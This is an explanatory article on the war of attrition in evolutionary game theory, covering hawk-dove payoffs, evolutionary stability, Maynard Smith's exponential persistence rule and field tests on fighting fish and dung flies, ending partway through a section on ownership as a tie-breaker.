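# The war of attrition: contests over shared resources, from animal behaviour to intellectual property

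## Contests, payoffs and evolutionary stability: the background

The war of attrition is a contest in which each side's losses grow for as long as both stay, and the side that stays longer wins the prize. It belongs to game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The biologist John Maynard Smith developed it in the early 1970s to explain how animals settle disputes by display. Economists later used it to study rival firms, lawsuits and bargaining, and in 2015 Manuel Chávez-Angeles and Patricia Sánchez-Medina applied it to disputes over pirated media and traditional medicine. All these uses rest on a few ideas about payoffs and stability that came from a problem in biology.

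### Why animals hold back

Males of the same species often fight with weapons poorly suited to injuring a rival, or hold back from using dangerous ones. This is puzzling because the winner gains mates, rank or territory and so tends to leave more offspring, and selection might therefore be expected to favour the deadliest weapons and animals ready to use them. *The Logic of Animal Conflict* (Maynard Smith and Price, 1973) gives three examples. In many snake species, the males wrestle without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together but do not strike when an opponent turns away and exposes its side. The Arabian oryx has horns that point so far backward that two males must kneel with their heads between their knees to aim them at each other.

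Most biologists then thought that restraint in fighting is good for the species. The biologist Julian Huxley argued that dangerous weapons are rare because their use "would militate against the survival of the species", and Maynard Smith (1974) quotes him in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* as an example of the common view. But this view doesn't explain how restraint would last. In a population of snakes that only wrestle, a mutant male that bites would win his fights and leave more offspring than his neighbours, so biting would spread even if it harmed the species in the long run. Group selection, in which whole populations thrive or die out according to the habits of their members, could in principle preserve restraint. Maynard Smith and Price did not rule it out, but they thought it effective only in rather special circumstances, and restrained fighting is found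 in a great many species. So they asked whether holding back could benefit the individual animal.

Price had an early form of the answer. He had sent *Nature* a manuscript on how animals that retaliate could do well. According to *John Maynard Smith and Evolutionary Game Theory* (Sigmund, 2005), Maynard Smith liked the idea but could not recommend a paper that long. He worked out a formal theory himself and then found that Price had never published.

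Their joint paper tested the idea by computer. At each move of a simulated contest an animal could use harmless "conventional" tactics, use dangerous ones, or retreat. Every dangerous move had a 10% chance of seriously injuring the opponent. Winning earned 60 points and a serious injury cost 100, with small adjustments for scratches and for time saved. Five strategies met in all 15 pairings, 2,000 contests for each:

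- Hawk always fought dangerously.
- Mouse never did, and fled from any opponent that did.
- Bully attacked, but backed off if the opponent kept hitting back.
- Retaliator fought conventionally unless attacked.
- Prober-Retaliator behaved like Retaliator but now and then attacked unprovoked.

In a population of Hawks, a Hawk averaged −19.5 points per contest, while a Mouse averaged +19.5 because it ran away unhurt. A population of Hawks would therefore not last. Retaliators did much better. In a population of Retaliators, a Retaliator earned 29.0 points, and no other strategy earned more.

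### A small game: hawk-dove

Biologists usually teach the argument through a simpler game called hawk-dove. Many accounts credit the game to the 1973 paper, but Leimar and McNamara (2023) point out in *Game theory in biology* that this is, strictly speaking, wrong. Maynard Smith and Parker (1976) set out the game in its usual form in *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests*.

Two players contest a prize worth V, and each can play hawk or dove. A hawk escalates, and continues until it is injured or its opponent retreats. A dove displays, and retreats if its opponent escalates. A player's payoff is what it gains or loses, and depends on both players' strategies. If V = 4 and an injury reduces a player's payoff by D = 10, two hawks that meet are equally likely to win or be injured, so each has an expected payoff of (4 − 10)/2 = −3. A hawk that meets a dove takes the whole prize and the dove gets nothing.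 Two doves share the prize and get 2 each.

| Payoff to | against a hawk | against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| a hawk | −3 | 4 |
| a dove | 0 | 2 |

A dominant strategy is best whatever the rival does. This game has none, because hawk is the better reply to a dove (4 against 2) and dove is the better reply to a hawk (0 against −3). If the injury cost were only 3, two hawks would expect +0.5 each, so hawk would be the better reply to either strategy and everyone would escalate.

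When no strategy dominates, one can look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating alone. One hawk facing one dove is a Nash equilibrium, since the hawk would drop from 4 to 2 by turning dove, and the dove from 0 to −3 by turning hawk. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) states that hawk-dove has no equilibrium without randomising, which is true only if both players must use the same strategy.) But two animals can coordinate on this equilibrium only if they have a cue, such as which arrived first, to determine which of them plays hawk. Without a cue, every animal has to follow the same rule, and neither "always hawk" nor "always dove" is a best reply to itself.

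The rule that works is a mixed strategy, one that picks among actions at random with fixed probabilities. Suppose opponents play hawk with probability p. Then

- playing hawk earns −3p + 4(1 − p) = 4 − 7p on average;
- playing dove earns 0p + 2(1 − p) = 2 − 2p.

Hawks get a higher payoff than doves when they are scarce, so their share of the population, p, grows until they become common enough to do worse than doves. The two payoffs are equal, at 1.2, when p = 0.4. Whenever the injury cost D exceeds the value of the prize V, the stable share of hawks is V/D.

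A population can have this mix without any animal choosing at random, if 40% of its members are hawks for life. The average payoffs are the same if each animal instead plays hawk in 40% of its contests. The mathematician John Nash, after whom the equilibrium is named, had already interpreted mixed strategies this way. A part of his 1949 thesis that long went unpublished, which Sigmund quotes, treats them as the average behaviour of populations whose members need not reason much.

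With 40% hawks, a hawk meets a hawk in only 16% of contests, and the other 84% end without injury. Restraint is the usual outcome even though no animal acts for the good of the species. The species would do better with only doves, which would average 2 per contest instead of 1.2, but such a population could not last because a lone hawk in it would earn 4.

### Evolutionary stability

An evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS, is a strategy that, once common in a population, no rare alternative can displace by selection. Write E(A, B) for the expected payoff of playing A against B. Then strategy I is an ESS if, for every alternative J, one of these holds:

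1. E(I, I) > E(J, I), or
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I) and E(I, J) > E(J, J).

A rare mutant J almost always meets I, so the first comparison normally decides whether it spreads. If the two payoffs tie, selection does not hold the mutant back, and its numbers can drift upward until mutants regularly meet each other. To resist invasion, I must then do better against J than J does against itself.

The hawk-dove game requires the second condition. Let strategy I play hawk with probability 0.4 and strategy J play hawk with another probability q. Against I, hawk and dove both earn 1.2, so every J also earns 1.2 and the first condition gives a tie. Against J, I earns 0.4(4 − 7q) + 0.6(2 − 2q) = 2.8 − 4q, while J earns 2 − 5q². The difference is 5(q − 0.4)², which is positive for every q other than 0.4, so the mixture is an ESS. For instance, a mutant that always plays hawk gets −3 against another such mutant,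 while I gets −1.2 against that mutant.

Every ESS is a Nash equilibrium, but not every Nash equilibrium is an ESS, and some games have no ESS. In an appendix to Maynard Smith's paper, the mathematician John Haigh proved that a game with two pure (unrandomised) strategies always has an ESS, except in trivial cases, and that a game with three may not. Rock-paper-scissors is a familiar three-strategy game with no ESS.

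Retaliator fails the second condition in the 1973 simulation, so by the strict definition it is not an ESS. A Mouse earned 29.0 against Retaliators, exactly what Retaliators earned against each other, and both earned 29.0 against Mice. Neither starts a dangerous fight, so they behave identically when together, and nothing stops Mice from drifting into a population of Retaliators. Maynard Smith and Price noticed part of this, and calculated that once Mice pass 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliator replaces Retaliator as the main type. In 1975 Gale and Eaves found a second stable outcome for the same five strategies, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies (about 58% Hawks, on the published averages). Maynard Smith and Parker accepted the correction, under which the outcome a species reaches depends on how its ancestors behaved.

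Retaliation has also lost support as an explanation, although the 1973 paper's method has held up better. Reviewing fifty years of work, Leimar and McNamara conclude that fights are dangerous when losers can expect little future reproduction. Newly emerged honeybee queens, for example, fight to the death because at most one can inherit the colony. The 1973 paper already had a version of this idea, since Hawk became its best strategy once the payoff for retreating unhurt was as low as the payoff for being seriously injured.

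Richard Lewontin had already applied game theory to evolution in 1961, but he modelled whole populations playing against nature. Maynard Smith said he owed more to Robert MacArthur (1965) and William Hamilton (1967), who studied sex ratios, where the best choice for one parent depends on what other parents do.

### One scale for food, time and injury

A prize of 4 and an injury of 10 can be compared only if both are measured in the same units. For human conflicts, game theorists use utilities, numbers that represent how strongly a person prefers each outcome, but Maynard Smith asked how a financial reward and a death could be put on one such scale. He thought this difficulty disappears with animals, at least in principle. Food, injury and time spent on display all change the number of offspring an animal can expect to leave, so they can all be measured by their effect on fitness. Game theory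 can also be applied to animals without assuming that they are rational because, as Maynard Smith (1989) later wrote in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?*, "natural selection replaces reason".

On this scale, the prize is how much more winning is worth than losing. For two birds that want the same territory, it is the breeding success expected there minus what the loser can expect in the next-best place. If an equally rich territory next door is empty, a bird gains little by winning.

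For most species, nobody knows how a contest affects survival and reproduction. Massote, Palaoro and colleagues (2025) would ideally have used this effect to compare contests across 36 species in *Do lifetime contest costs affect the evolution of assessment strategies?*. Instead, they had to judge costs from behaviour and anatomy, such as physical contact and the use of weapons.

### Tournaments and displays

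The hawk-dove game does not explain how two doves, which only display, reach a decision. Maynard Smith and Parker assume that they settle the contest without wasting much time, each with an equal chance of winning, while the Stanford Encyclopedia has them divide the prize equally. Each dove gets 2 on average under either assumption, although getting half a carcass is different from having an even chance of winning a whole territory. How doves settle their contests also affects the stable share of hawks. If two doves used up the whole value of the prize in displaying at each other, each would net 0 on average, and the stable share of hawks would rise from 0.4 to 4/7, or about 0.57.

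Maynard Smith took up this gap in 1974 and began by distinguishing two kinds of harmless contest. In a tournament, such as two male deer locking antlers and pushing, the larger, stronger, healthier animal wins. A display involves no physical contact, or none that decides the outcome, and the animal that continues longer wins.

Although the deer that can push for longer also wins, Maynard Smith argues for treating the two kinds of contest separately because size and persistence have different drawbacks. An animal cannot change its size from one contest to the next, but it can change how long it displays. A big body has drawbacks outside the contest, for example in escaping predators, whereas persistence takes time and energy during the contest itself. In a display, the winner uses up that time and energy just as the loser does.

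He conceded that real contests may not divide so neatly, and they don't. The absence of physical contact is a poor guide to whether the model will fit. Red deer stags stand apart and take turns to roar, which looks like a pure display. Roaring matches settle about half of their fights, according to figures cited in *The Human Anger Face Likely Carries a Dual-Signaling Function*, but a stag's roar also carries information about its chances in a real fight, so the outcome depends partly on strength. In the comparison across species, Massote and colleagues expected animals in low-cost contests to quit on reaching their own cost limit, as in a war of attrition, and animals in high-cost contests to assess their rival. Instead, the species with high-cost contests consistently went by their own limits, and those with low-cost contests showed no consistent rule.

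### The rules of the war of attrition

In an idealised display, two contestants compete for a prize that is worth the same to both and that only one can have. Each chooses a persistence time, the longest it is prepared to stay, and neither knows the other's choice during the contest. While both stay, they incur losses at the same rate, and neither can injure the other. When one concedes, the other takes the prize and the losses stop. Both have then lost the same amount, set by the loser's persistence time, however much longer the winner was prepared to stay.

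In a 1997 interview, Web of Stories' *Game theory*, Maynard Smith explained the war of attrition with a $10 prize. If one player is prepared to spend $7 and the other $3, the second concedes once each has spent $3, leaving the first $7 ahead and the second $3 behind. If the second is instead prepared to spend $8, the first concedes once each has spent $7, leaving the second $3 ahead and the first $7 behind. The amount each player should be prepared to spend depends on the other's limit, which they can't see. Maynard Smith and Price had already found that no fixed amount is stable in this game, and that the stable rule is a mixed strategy, with persistence times drawn from an exponential distribution.

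## The basic waiting contest and its equilibrium

Persistence time, m, can be measured as the amount a contestant is prepared to lose, as in the $10 example, in the same units as the prize V. Maynard Smith derived the stable rule in 1974 by showing that no fixed limit is stable, then looking for a random rule under which every limit does equally well.

### No fixed persistence time is stable

Suppose the prize is worth 10 and every animal in a population is prepared to lose 3. To avoid ties, Maynard Smith adds a tiny random amount to each limit, so each contestant wins half the time and gets 5 − 3 = 2 on average. A mutant prepared to lose 3.1 wins every time and gets 7, so it spreads. The same happens for any prize worth V and any fixed limit m, because residents average V/2 − m while a mutant that stays slightly longer gets V − m.

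No fixed limit is stable, even one so high that nobody can profitably exceed it. If every animal is prepared to lose 12, both sides lose 12 in every contest and the average payoff is −7, so a mutant that concedes at once does much better by getting 0. Once such mutants are common, any animal that stays a moment longer wins the prize while losing almost nothing, and limits start to climb again. Kenneth Prestwich, in his teaching notes for the College of the Holy Cross, compares this to rock-paper-scissors, where every fixed choice loses to some other choice.

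### Making every persistence time earn the same

A stable rule must therefore be a mixed strategy and, as in the hawk-dove game, everything in the mixture must earn the same.

Let p(x) be the probability density of persistence times in the population, and S(x) the share of contestants prepared to stay past x. An animal that picks m wins if its rival's limit x is below m, and then gets V − x. Otherwise it loses m. Its expected payoff is

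E(m) = ∫₀ᵐ (V − x) p(x) dx − m S(m).

For every m to earn the same, E(m) must not change as m increases, so its derivative must be zero. The derivative is (V − m) p(m) + m p(m) − S(m). The two terms in m p(m) cancel, which leaves

V p(m) = S(m).

This equation compares the cost and benefit of staying slightly longer. An animal that has stayed to m can continue for a further small cost δ. Its rival concedes in that interval with probability δ p(m)/S(m), and the animal then gains V. The expected gain equals the extra cost if p(m)/S(m) = 1/V. The ratio p(m)/S(m) is the concession rate, the chance per unit of time (here, of cost) that a contestant still in the contest concedes. It has to equal 1/V throughout the contest.

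Only the exponential distribution has a constant concession rate, so

S(x) = e^(−x/V) and p(x) = (1/V) e^(−x/V).

With V = 10, half of all contestants have a limit below 10 × ln 2, or about 6.9, and the average limit is 10. About 37% are prepared to lose more than the prize is worth, but most of them don't, because the contest ends when the first contestant concedes. Both contestants lose the lower of the two limits, which averages 5. Each side loses more than 10 in only 14% of contests, and in those even the winner would have done better to concede at once.

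Each contestant has an even chance of winning the prize of 10 and loses 5 on average by waiting, so its expected payoff is zero. It must be zero because conceding at once earns zero, and at the equilibrium every persistence time has the same expected payoff. Together, the two contestants lose 10 on average by waiting, which is the whole value of the prize. Economists call this rent dissipation.

### Stability against mutants

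Every waiting time earns the same payoff against the exponential rule, I, so the rule is a Nash equilibrium. For the same reason, any mutant J does as well against I as I does against itself, which is a tie on the first condition for an ESS. The exponential rule is therefore stable only if it meets the second condition, that I does better against J than J does against itself.

Maynard Smith checks this for mutants that always stay to a fixed m. Against such a mutant, I has a probability e^(−m/V) of outlasting it and getting V − m, and otherwise loses its own limit. This comes to 2V e^(−m/V) − V on average. Two mutants that meet average V/2 − m. The advantage of I is therefore

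E(I, J) − E(J, J) = 2V e^(−m/V) − 3V/2 + m.

The derivative with respect to m is 1 − 2e^(−m/V), which is zero at m = V ln 2, the median limit. The advantage is smallest there, at V(ln 2 − 1/2), or about 0.19V. Since this is positive, no mutant with a fixed persistence time can spread. With V = 10, the mutant at the smallest disadvantage has a limit of 6.9. Animals that follow I break even against it, while two such mutants lose 1.9 each on average when they meet.

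Maynard Smith's proof doesn't cover mutants that randomise. He had no doubt about the solution, but he told the mathematician Chris Cannings that the proof was incomplete. According to Bishop, Broom and Southwell's *Chris Cannings* (2019), Cannings took this as a challenge and published a full proof with his student Tim Bishop in 1976.

There is a short way to see why the result holds for all mutants. Let S_J(x) be the share of J's persistence times that lie beyond x. The expected cost of a contest between I and J is the integral of S(x) S_J(x), since the contest reaches x only if both stay that long. Because E(I, I) and E(J, I) are both zero, the advantage of I equals E(I, J) + E(J, I) − E(I, I) − E(J, J). The prize drops out of this sum, since in each pairing exactly one contestant wins it. Only the costs remain, and they combine into a square:

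E(I, J) − E(J, J) = ∫₀^∞ (S(x) − S_J(x))² dx.

This is positive for every J that differs from I. For a fixed m, it reduces to Maynard Smith's formula.

As in the hawk-dove game, behaviour can vary because different animals have different fixed limits, or because each animal chooses a new limit for every contest. Like hawk-dove, the game also has asymmetric Nash equilibria, in which one contestant is prepared to lose more than V and the other concedes at once. Animals can use these equilibria only if they have a cue such as ownership.

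### Why past costs do not matter

At a constant concession rate, a rival that has already lost 20 is no more likely to concede in the next moment than it was at the start. With V = 10, each contestant always has an even chance of winning 10, with an expected further loss of 5. Past losses are gone whether it stays or leaves, so an animal that has lost 9 is no closer to winning and has no more reason to leave than when it began.

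The concession rate per second is c/V, where c is the cost of one second of contest. Doubling the prize therefore makes contests last twice as long. Doubling the cost per second makes them half as long, so the contestants lose the same total as before.

### Would the population starve?

Maynard Smith raised an objection to the zero payoff. If animals use energy to compete for food, they would seem to burn all the energy they get from eating in these contests, and no such population could survive. He answered that the loser can look for other food, so the winner's gain, V, is only the energy the loser must spend on finding it, not all the energy in the food.

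Suppose an item contains 100 units of energy and finding another, uncontested one takes 10. Then V = 10, and each contestant uses 5 units on average in the contest. On average, the winner ends up with 95 units and the loser has 85 after finding another item. The mean of these, 90, is what an animal would have if it conceded at once and went searching.

The contest is still wasteful. If the two animals settled after a very short random time, they would average almost 95, and Maynard Smith notes that selection between groups would favour this. Individual selection does not, because any animal that stayed a little longer would win. Nalebuff and Riley (1985) call the zero gain a "rather unsatisfactory feature" of the equilibrium and note that it disappears when contestants value the prize differently and each knows only its own valuation.

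A more serious difficulty is that, for many animals, the main cost of a long contest is missing other opportunities, and how much they miss depends on what the other animals are doing. Eriksson, Lindgren and Lundh, in *War of attrition with implicit time cost*, modelled this by removing the direct cost of time. In their model, animals that persist longer win more often but take part in fewer contests. The winner of each contest scores 1 and the loser scores k, a consolation prize between 0 and 1.

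With a direct cost of time, only the difference between winning and losing matters, so V = 1 − k and the consolation prize k has no separate effect. Without a direct cost, there is still a stationary mix for every k, with exponential persistence times among the animals free to start a contest, but k is crucial to its stability. In simulations, the population kept cycling between shorter and longer waiting times when k = 0.1 but settled down when k = 0.3. The exponential shape therefore seems fairly robust, but its stability depends on how the costs arise.

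### Why displays should not reveal intentions

An animal that showed its rival how long it would stay might save them both time, but Maynard Smith argued that selection would oppose this. An unsupported claim is useless, because if the animal that announced the shorter time always left, every animal would announce that it would stay forever. He therefore assumed that announcements are accurate and that an animal can't change its limit after announcing it, while its rival reveals nothing and is free to react.

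If an animal announces a limit m below V, its rival can outlast it, so the announcer loses m and the rival gains V − m. If the announced limit is above V, the rival can ignore it and draw a limit from the exponential distribution as usual, and the announcer's expected payoff is then zero. Silent animals also expect zero against each other, so announcing a limit is never better than staying silent, and it is worse when the limit is below V. Maynard Smith therefore predicted that an animal should display at constant intensity until it leaves.

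The argument is weak where the announced limit is above V. With V = 10, an animal that draws its limit as usual against a rival bound to stay to 12 loses about 4 on average, whereas conceding at once would lose it nothing. While announcers are rare, this loss hardly affects its fitness. But animals that gave way to such announcements would do slightly better, and if such animals became common, announcing would become advantageous. Maynard Smith's conclusion is safer if animals cannot bind themselves, since a rival then has no reason to believe any announcement.

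The conclusion also applies only to signals of intention. The model leaves out signals of strength, such as a stag's roar, because its contestants are equally strong. Some later versions assume constant intensity instead of deriving it. In the textbook supplement *Chapter 11 Web Topics*, from Oxford University Press, contestants may not vary the intensity or rate of their display, because doing so would make cheating possible. In such versions, steady displays in real animals would support an assumption of the model but would not confirm a prediction.

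### Auctions and races that look similar

Economists often describe the war of attrition as an auction in which the higher bidder wins and both bidders pay the lower bid. In an ordinary all-pay auction, each side pays its own bid. If the bids are 7 and 3, both sides pay 3 in a war of attrition, but in an all-pay auction the winner pays 7 and the loser pays 3. The all-pay auction suits contests in which both sides commit their spending in advance, such as two firms that each build a prototype to win the same contract.

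Nobody would bid more than V in an all-pay auction, since even the winner would take a loss. In the symmetric equilibrium, bids are spread evenly between 0 and V. The expected payoff is again zero, and the two bidders again spend V between them on average. But this equilibrium isn't evolutionarily stable. Against a mutant that always pays m, the even spread earns V/2 − m, the same as two mutants earn against each other, so selection doesn't remove them. Biologists know the game as Parker's model, and Bishop and colleagues note that it has no ESS in general.

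The dollar auction, which the economist Martin Shubik described in 1971, is a third game. An auctioneer sells a dollar to the highest bidder, but the second-highest bidder must pay too. Someone who has bid 95 cents and faces a rival bid of a dollar will lose 95 cents by stopping, but only 5 cents if a bid of $1.05 wins. The rival then faces the same choice, and bidding can go far beyond a dollar. Here too, bidders are mistaken if they count past costs as a reason to stay. The auction differs from a war of attrition because bidders take turns and each raise adds only to the bidder's own cost, whereas in a war of attrition both sides' losses grow together for as long as neither acts.

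A preemption game reverses the incentives of a war of attrition, in which each player wants its rival to move first. For example, two firms may both gain by waiting for a market to grow before they launch a product, but the one that launches first takes the market, so each wants to launch just before the other.

### Changing costs and prizes

The 1974 model assumes that costs grow at a steady rate and that the prize keeps its value. Both assumptions are doubtful for real contests, because animals tire and food can spoil or escape during the contest. Norman, Taylor and Robertson (1977), in *Stable equilibrium strategies and penalty functions in a game of attrition*, extended the model to costs that rise unevenly. Bishop and Cannings (1978) then let both the cost and the prize depend on how long the contest has lasted.

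If the cost of a contest of length x is g(x) and the prize is then worth f(x), the concession rate at x becomes g′(x)/f(x), the cost of staying another moment divided by what winning is worth at that moment. The density of persistence times is

p(x) = (g′(x)/f(x)) exp(−∫₀ˣ g′(t)/f(t) dt).

With a constant prize and g(x) = x, this is Maynard Smith's distribution. If contestants tire, so that each second costs more than the one before, the concession rate rises and very long contests become rarer. A shrinking prize has the same effect. Nobody should leave during a stretch in which staying costs nothing.

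Bishop and Cannings also showed that, under reasonable assumptions, such a game has either one ESS or none. This follows from their 1976 theorem that if one ESS uses a certain set of persistence times, no other ESS can use only times from that set. An ESS that uses all possible times must therefore be the only one. The result applies to contestants who can't tell their roles apart, but cues such as ownership allow other stable strategies.

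*A dynamic programming approach to evolutionarily stable strategy theory* (2016) discusses research on contests with a maximum length. Suppose that the prize is worth V = 10, that nobody can lose more than 15, and that two contestants who both stay to the end have equal chances of winning. The equal-payoff condition then gives the usual exponential distribution of limits up to 10, and the remaining 37% of contestants stay to the end. Leaving between 10 and 15 would only add to a contestant's losses, because any rival still in the contest will stay to the end.

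Cannings later worked with John Haigh on contests among several animals for a single prize. If all the animals choose their limits at the start, then at equilibrium the highest limit among any animal's rivals is exponentially distributed. Individual animals therefore tend to concede sooner than they would against a single rival. With V = 10, the median limit falls from 6.9 for two contestants to 2.9 for three.

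### Fighting fish

The model makes two predictions that biologists can test by observation. Contests should vary greatly in length, and the eventual loser should behave like the eventual winner until shortly before it leaves. In 1974 the best evidence Maynard Smith knew of was a study of Siamese fighting fish by M. J. A. Simpson (1968). The contests varied widely in length, and winners and losers showed no significant or consistent differences in behaviour until close to the end.

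Both findings fit Maynard Smith's model, but he admitted that it doesn't explain why the fish have so many different displays. If only how long an animal stayed mattered, one display would be enough.

More recent work on the same species suggests that the variety matters. In *Complex strategies*, Kareklas, Kunc and Arnott (2022) analysed 120 staged contests between males. The fish usually began with frontal displays, extending their gill covers, and then turned to display their sides. The fish the researchers followed attacked in only 36 of the contests. The researchers counted the fish that retreated more as the loser. Behaviour accounted for less than 7% of the variation in which fish won, so it was a poor guide to the outcome, much as Simpson had found.

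But the fish matched their opponents' displays, attacks and retreats, and retreated more from relatively large opponents. Information they could gain during the contest accounted for about 43% of the variation in behaviour that the statistical models explained, more than the value of the territory, body size or individual aggressiveness. This conflicts with the assumption that each animal decides at the start how long to persist and learns nothing afterwards.

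### Dung flies

Variable contest lengths and similar behaviour are loose predictions, and a stricter test needs estimates of the value of the prize and the cost per second of competing for it. In *Dung Fly Struggles*, Parker and Thompson (1980) knew of no earlier attempt to estimate them. They studied male dung flies, which gather around fresh cattle droppings, mate with females that come to lay eggs there, and guard them until they finish laying. Other males sometimes try to take a female over. A takeover can be worth a lot because the last male to mate fertilises about 80% of the eggs still to be laid.

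A contest ends when the loser reaches its limit, so an observer never learns how much longer the winner would have stayed. Both contestants stay past x with probability e^(−x/V) × e^(−x/V) = e^(−2x/V). Contest lengths should therefore also follow an exponential distribution, but with half the mean of the individual limits, and waiting should reduce each side's payoff by V/2 on average.

Parker and Thompson measured gains and losses in fertilised eggs. A male searching for females gains about 0.23 eggs per minute. They guessed from the oxygen use of other insects in flight that struggling uses 5 to 100 times as much energy as searching, so a second of struggle is equivalent to losing about 0.02 to 0.4 eggs. They estimated the prize from experiments on sperm competition, allowing for the time that the winner must still spend with the female. The prize was 12 to 22.5 eggs for both males during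 mating. During egg-laying it was 12 to 15 eggs for the holder but only 3 to 9 for the attacker, who would first have to spend time mating.

They timed 69 struggles in the field. The last column of the table gives the prize that the observed durations imply if the model is right.

| Struggles | Number | Mean length (seconds) | Exponential? | Implied prize (eggs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 69 | 28.2 | yes | 1.1–21.6 |
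| Mating, holder won | 29 | 17.0 | yes | 0.7–13.1 |
| Mating, attacker won | 3 | – | too few | – |
| Egg-laying, holder won | 23 | 24.5 | no | – |
| Egg-laying, holder won, without one outlier | 22 | 13.0 | yes | 0.5–10.0 |
| Egg-laying, attacker won | 14 | 37.9 | no | – |

Taken together, the struggles fit the model well. Their durations are exponentially distributed, and the range of prize values they imply covers nearly the whole range of direct estimates. But uncertainty about energy costs makes the implied range so wide that the model could hardly have failed this part of the test. The exponential shape isn't strong evidence either, because durations would also be exponential if struggles ended by accidents that were equally likely at every moment, such as a fly losing its grip.

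The model fits the data less well when the struggles are separated by winner. Holders won 52 and attackers 17, although identical contestants should win equally often. The model also implies that the length of a contest is unrelated to who wins it, but on the published averages, struggles lasted about 52 seconds when the attacker won and about 20 seconds when the holder won. In 92% to 93% of attacks, the attacker left without a struggle, usually after about a second.

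Parker and Thompson concluded that the symmetric model was probably the wrong one, and that males use the struggle to find out their relative strength. A struggle starts when the attacker touches the female, which removes much of the holder's positional advantage and makes relative strength worth assessing. Sigurjónsdóttir and Parker's follow-up, *Dung fly struggles*, reported that the attacker in a struggle is almost always the larger male, which suggests that small attackers leave before a struggle begins.

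### Do animals assess themselves or their rivals?

Since the 1980s biologists have mostly stopped testing whether contest durations are exponentially distributed and have instead asked what information animals use when deciding to leave. In self-assessment, an animal leaves when it reaches its own limit, whatever its rival is like. In mutual assessment, it compares its rival's strength with its own and leaves if it judges itself the weaker. Researchers try to tell the two apart by checking how contest length varies with the loser's strength and with the winner's.

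| Model | When a contestant leaves | Stronger loser | Stronger winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 war of attrition | at a random limit | no effect | no effect |
| Energetic war of attrition | at a limit set by its own strength | longer contest | no clear effect |
| Cumulative assessment | at its own limit, which the rival's blows bring closer | longer contest | shorter contest |
| Sequential assessment | when it judges itself the weaker | longer contest | shorter contest |

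Reviews often classify the energetic model as a war of attrition, since the animal that reaches its limit first still loses. But an animal's limit in this model depends on its strength, rather than being drawn at random as in Maynard Smith's model. Evidence for self-assessment therefore doesn't confirm the exponential distribution or zero payoff that his model predicts.

A good deal of evidence supports self-assessment. Pinto, Palaoro and Peixoto (2019), in *All by myself?*, combined studies of many species and found that contests last longer when the loser is stronger, with no clear pattern for winners. When rivals were equally matched, stronger pairs fought for longer. Results were similar for species that fight with physical contact and those that fight without it. They concluded that most species follow the rules of the war of attrition or its energetic version, but also found that in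 most species the animals' behaviour during contests was inconsistent with those models' assumptions.

The comparison by Massote and colleagues, which found self-assessment mainly in species with damaging contests, points to a similar problem. Of the species they compared, 22 fight with weapons. Among the other 14, five appeared to use self-assessment and five mutual assessment, while four fitted no model. Contests escalated from milder to more dangerous behaviour in about 91% of the species with weapons and 71% of the rest. Sequential assessment predicts this kind of consistent escalation, whereas contestants in the war of attrition have no reason to move through stages.

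A short contest between unequal rivals also doesn't prove that they assessed each other, although biologists used to treat it as a sign that they had. A weak loser usually faces a much stronger opponent, so large differences in strength will go with short contests even if only the loser's strength affects how long they last. Scientific American's *What Are Animals Thinking when They Face Off?* describes male orb-weaving spiders that stop grappling and stretch out their very long front legs, apparently to compare them. But the winner's size had no effect on how long these contests lasted, so the males seemed to be assessing only themselves.

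The opposite mistake is also possible. *Modelling animal contests based on spatio-temporal dynamics* uses a different mechanism, in which contestants behave like particles escaping from a potential well, to derive the trends that biologists associate with self-assessment and mutual assessment. If this is right, biologists can't tell from contest length alone which rule an animal uses.

A species may use more than one assessment rule. Chapin, Peixoto and Briffa (2019) argue that assessment differs between individuals, can change during a contest, and ranges from assessing only oneself to assessing only the opponent, with mutual assessment in the middle. Killifish, for example, compare sizes while they display but rely on their own limits once they start to attack. House crickets and fallow deer also seem to use different rules at different stages, according to *What Determines the Duration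 of War?*, which applies the same tests to human wars.

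## How ownership can settle a contest

Two people waiting each other out for $10 would do better to toss a coin. Each would then gain $5 on average, whereas at the random equilibrium of the war of attrition each gains nothing on average. Animals can't toss coins, but as Maynard Smith told Web of Stories in 1997, the coin only creates a difference between two players who were previously in the same position. Any difference that both of them notice could also settle the contest. An obvious one is which of them got there first, though Maynard Smith's first reaction was that this idea sounded too simple to be true.

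### The label argument

Maynard Smith worked the idea out in 1974 with arbitrary labels. In every contest one animal sees label A and the other sees label B, and each animal sees A half the time. The labels affect neither the prize nor what an animal loses by waiting. The rule to test is "on A, stay until you have lost M; on B, leave at once", where M is greater than the value of the prize, V. When both animals follow this rule, the one that sees A takes the prize without either having to wait, so each averages V/2 over many contests.

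An animal that ignores the label and always stays to m does worse. In half of its contests, the rival sees B and leaves, so the animal gets V. In the other half, the rival stays to M.

- If m is less than M, the animal loses m in those contests and averages V/2 − m/2 overall.
- If m is greater than M, it outlasts the rival and averages V − M/2, which is less than V/2 because M is greater than V.

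With V = 10 and M = 12, animals that follow the rule get an average payoff of 5. Among them, an animal that always stays to 3 averages 3.5, and one that always stays to 13 averages 4. An animal that draws its limit from the exponential distribution averages V e^(−M/V), or about 3.

The label rule can also spread through a population that plays the exponential rule. Every persistence time averages zero against the exponential rule, so the first few animals to use the label do as well against it as the others do. But when two label users meet, they average 5 each, which gives them the advantage. The exponential rule is therefore stable only where contestants have no label to use.

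The same reasoning applies to the hawk-dove game. With the earlier payoffs, animals that play hawk on A and dove on B average 2, compared with 1.2 in the random mixture, and none of them gets injured. Against these animals, one that always plays hawk averages 0.5 and one that always plays dove averages 1. When A stands for "owner", biologists call this rule "bourgeois".

In the war of attrition, the rule depends on a threat that its followers never carry out. If M were less than V, an animal that stayed slightly longer would win every contest at a net gain. But as long as every animal that sees B leaves at once, no animal finds out how long its rival would have stayed. An animal with a limit of 2 then does just as well as one with a limit of 12, so selection can't keep the threat strong unless something tests it from time to time. Maynard Smith's proof that the label rule beats any rule that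 ignores the label doesn't cover copies of the rule with a weaker threat. Parker and Rubenstein's *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts* calls the unused behaviour a "reserve strategy" and points out that a label rule is stable only if this behaviour would do enough damage.

### Why owners and not challengers?

The argument still holds if the labels are swapped. The rule "on A, leave at once; on B, stay to M" also earns V/2 and resists the same mutants. In a population that followed it, every owner would give up its territory to the first newcomer and then displace another owner.

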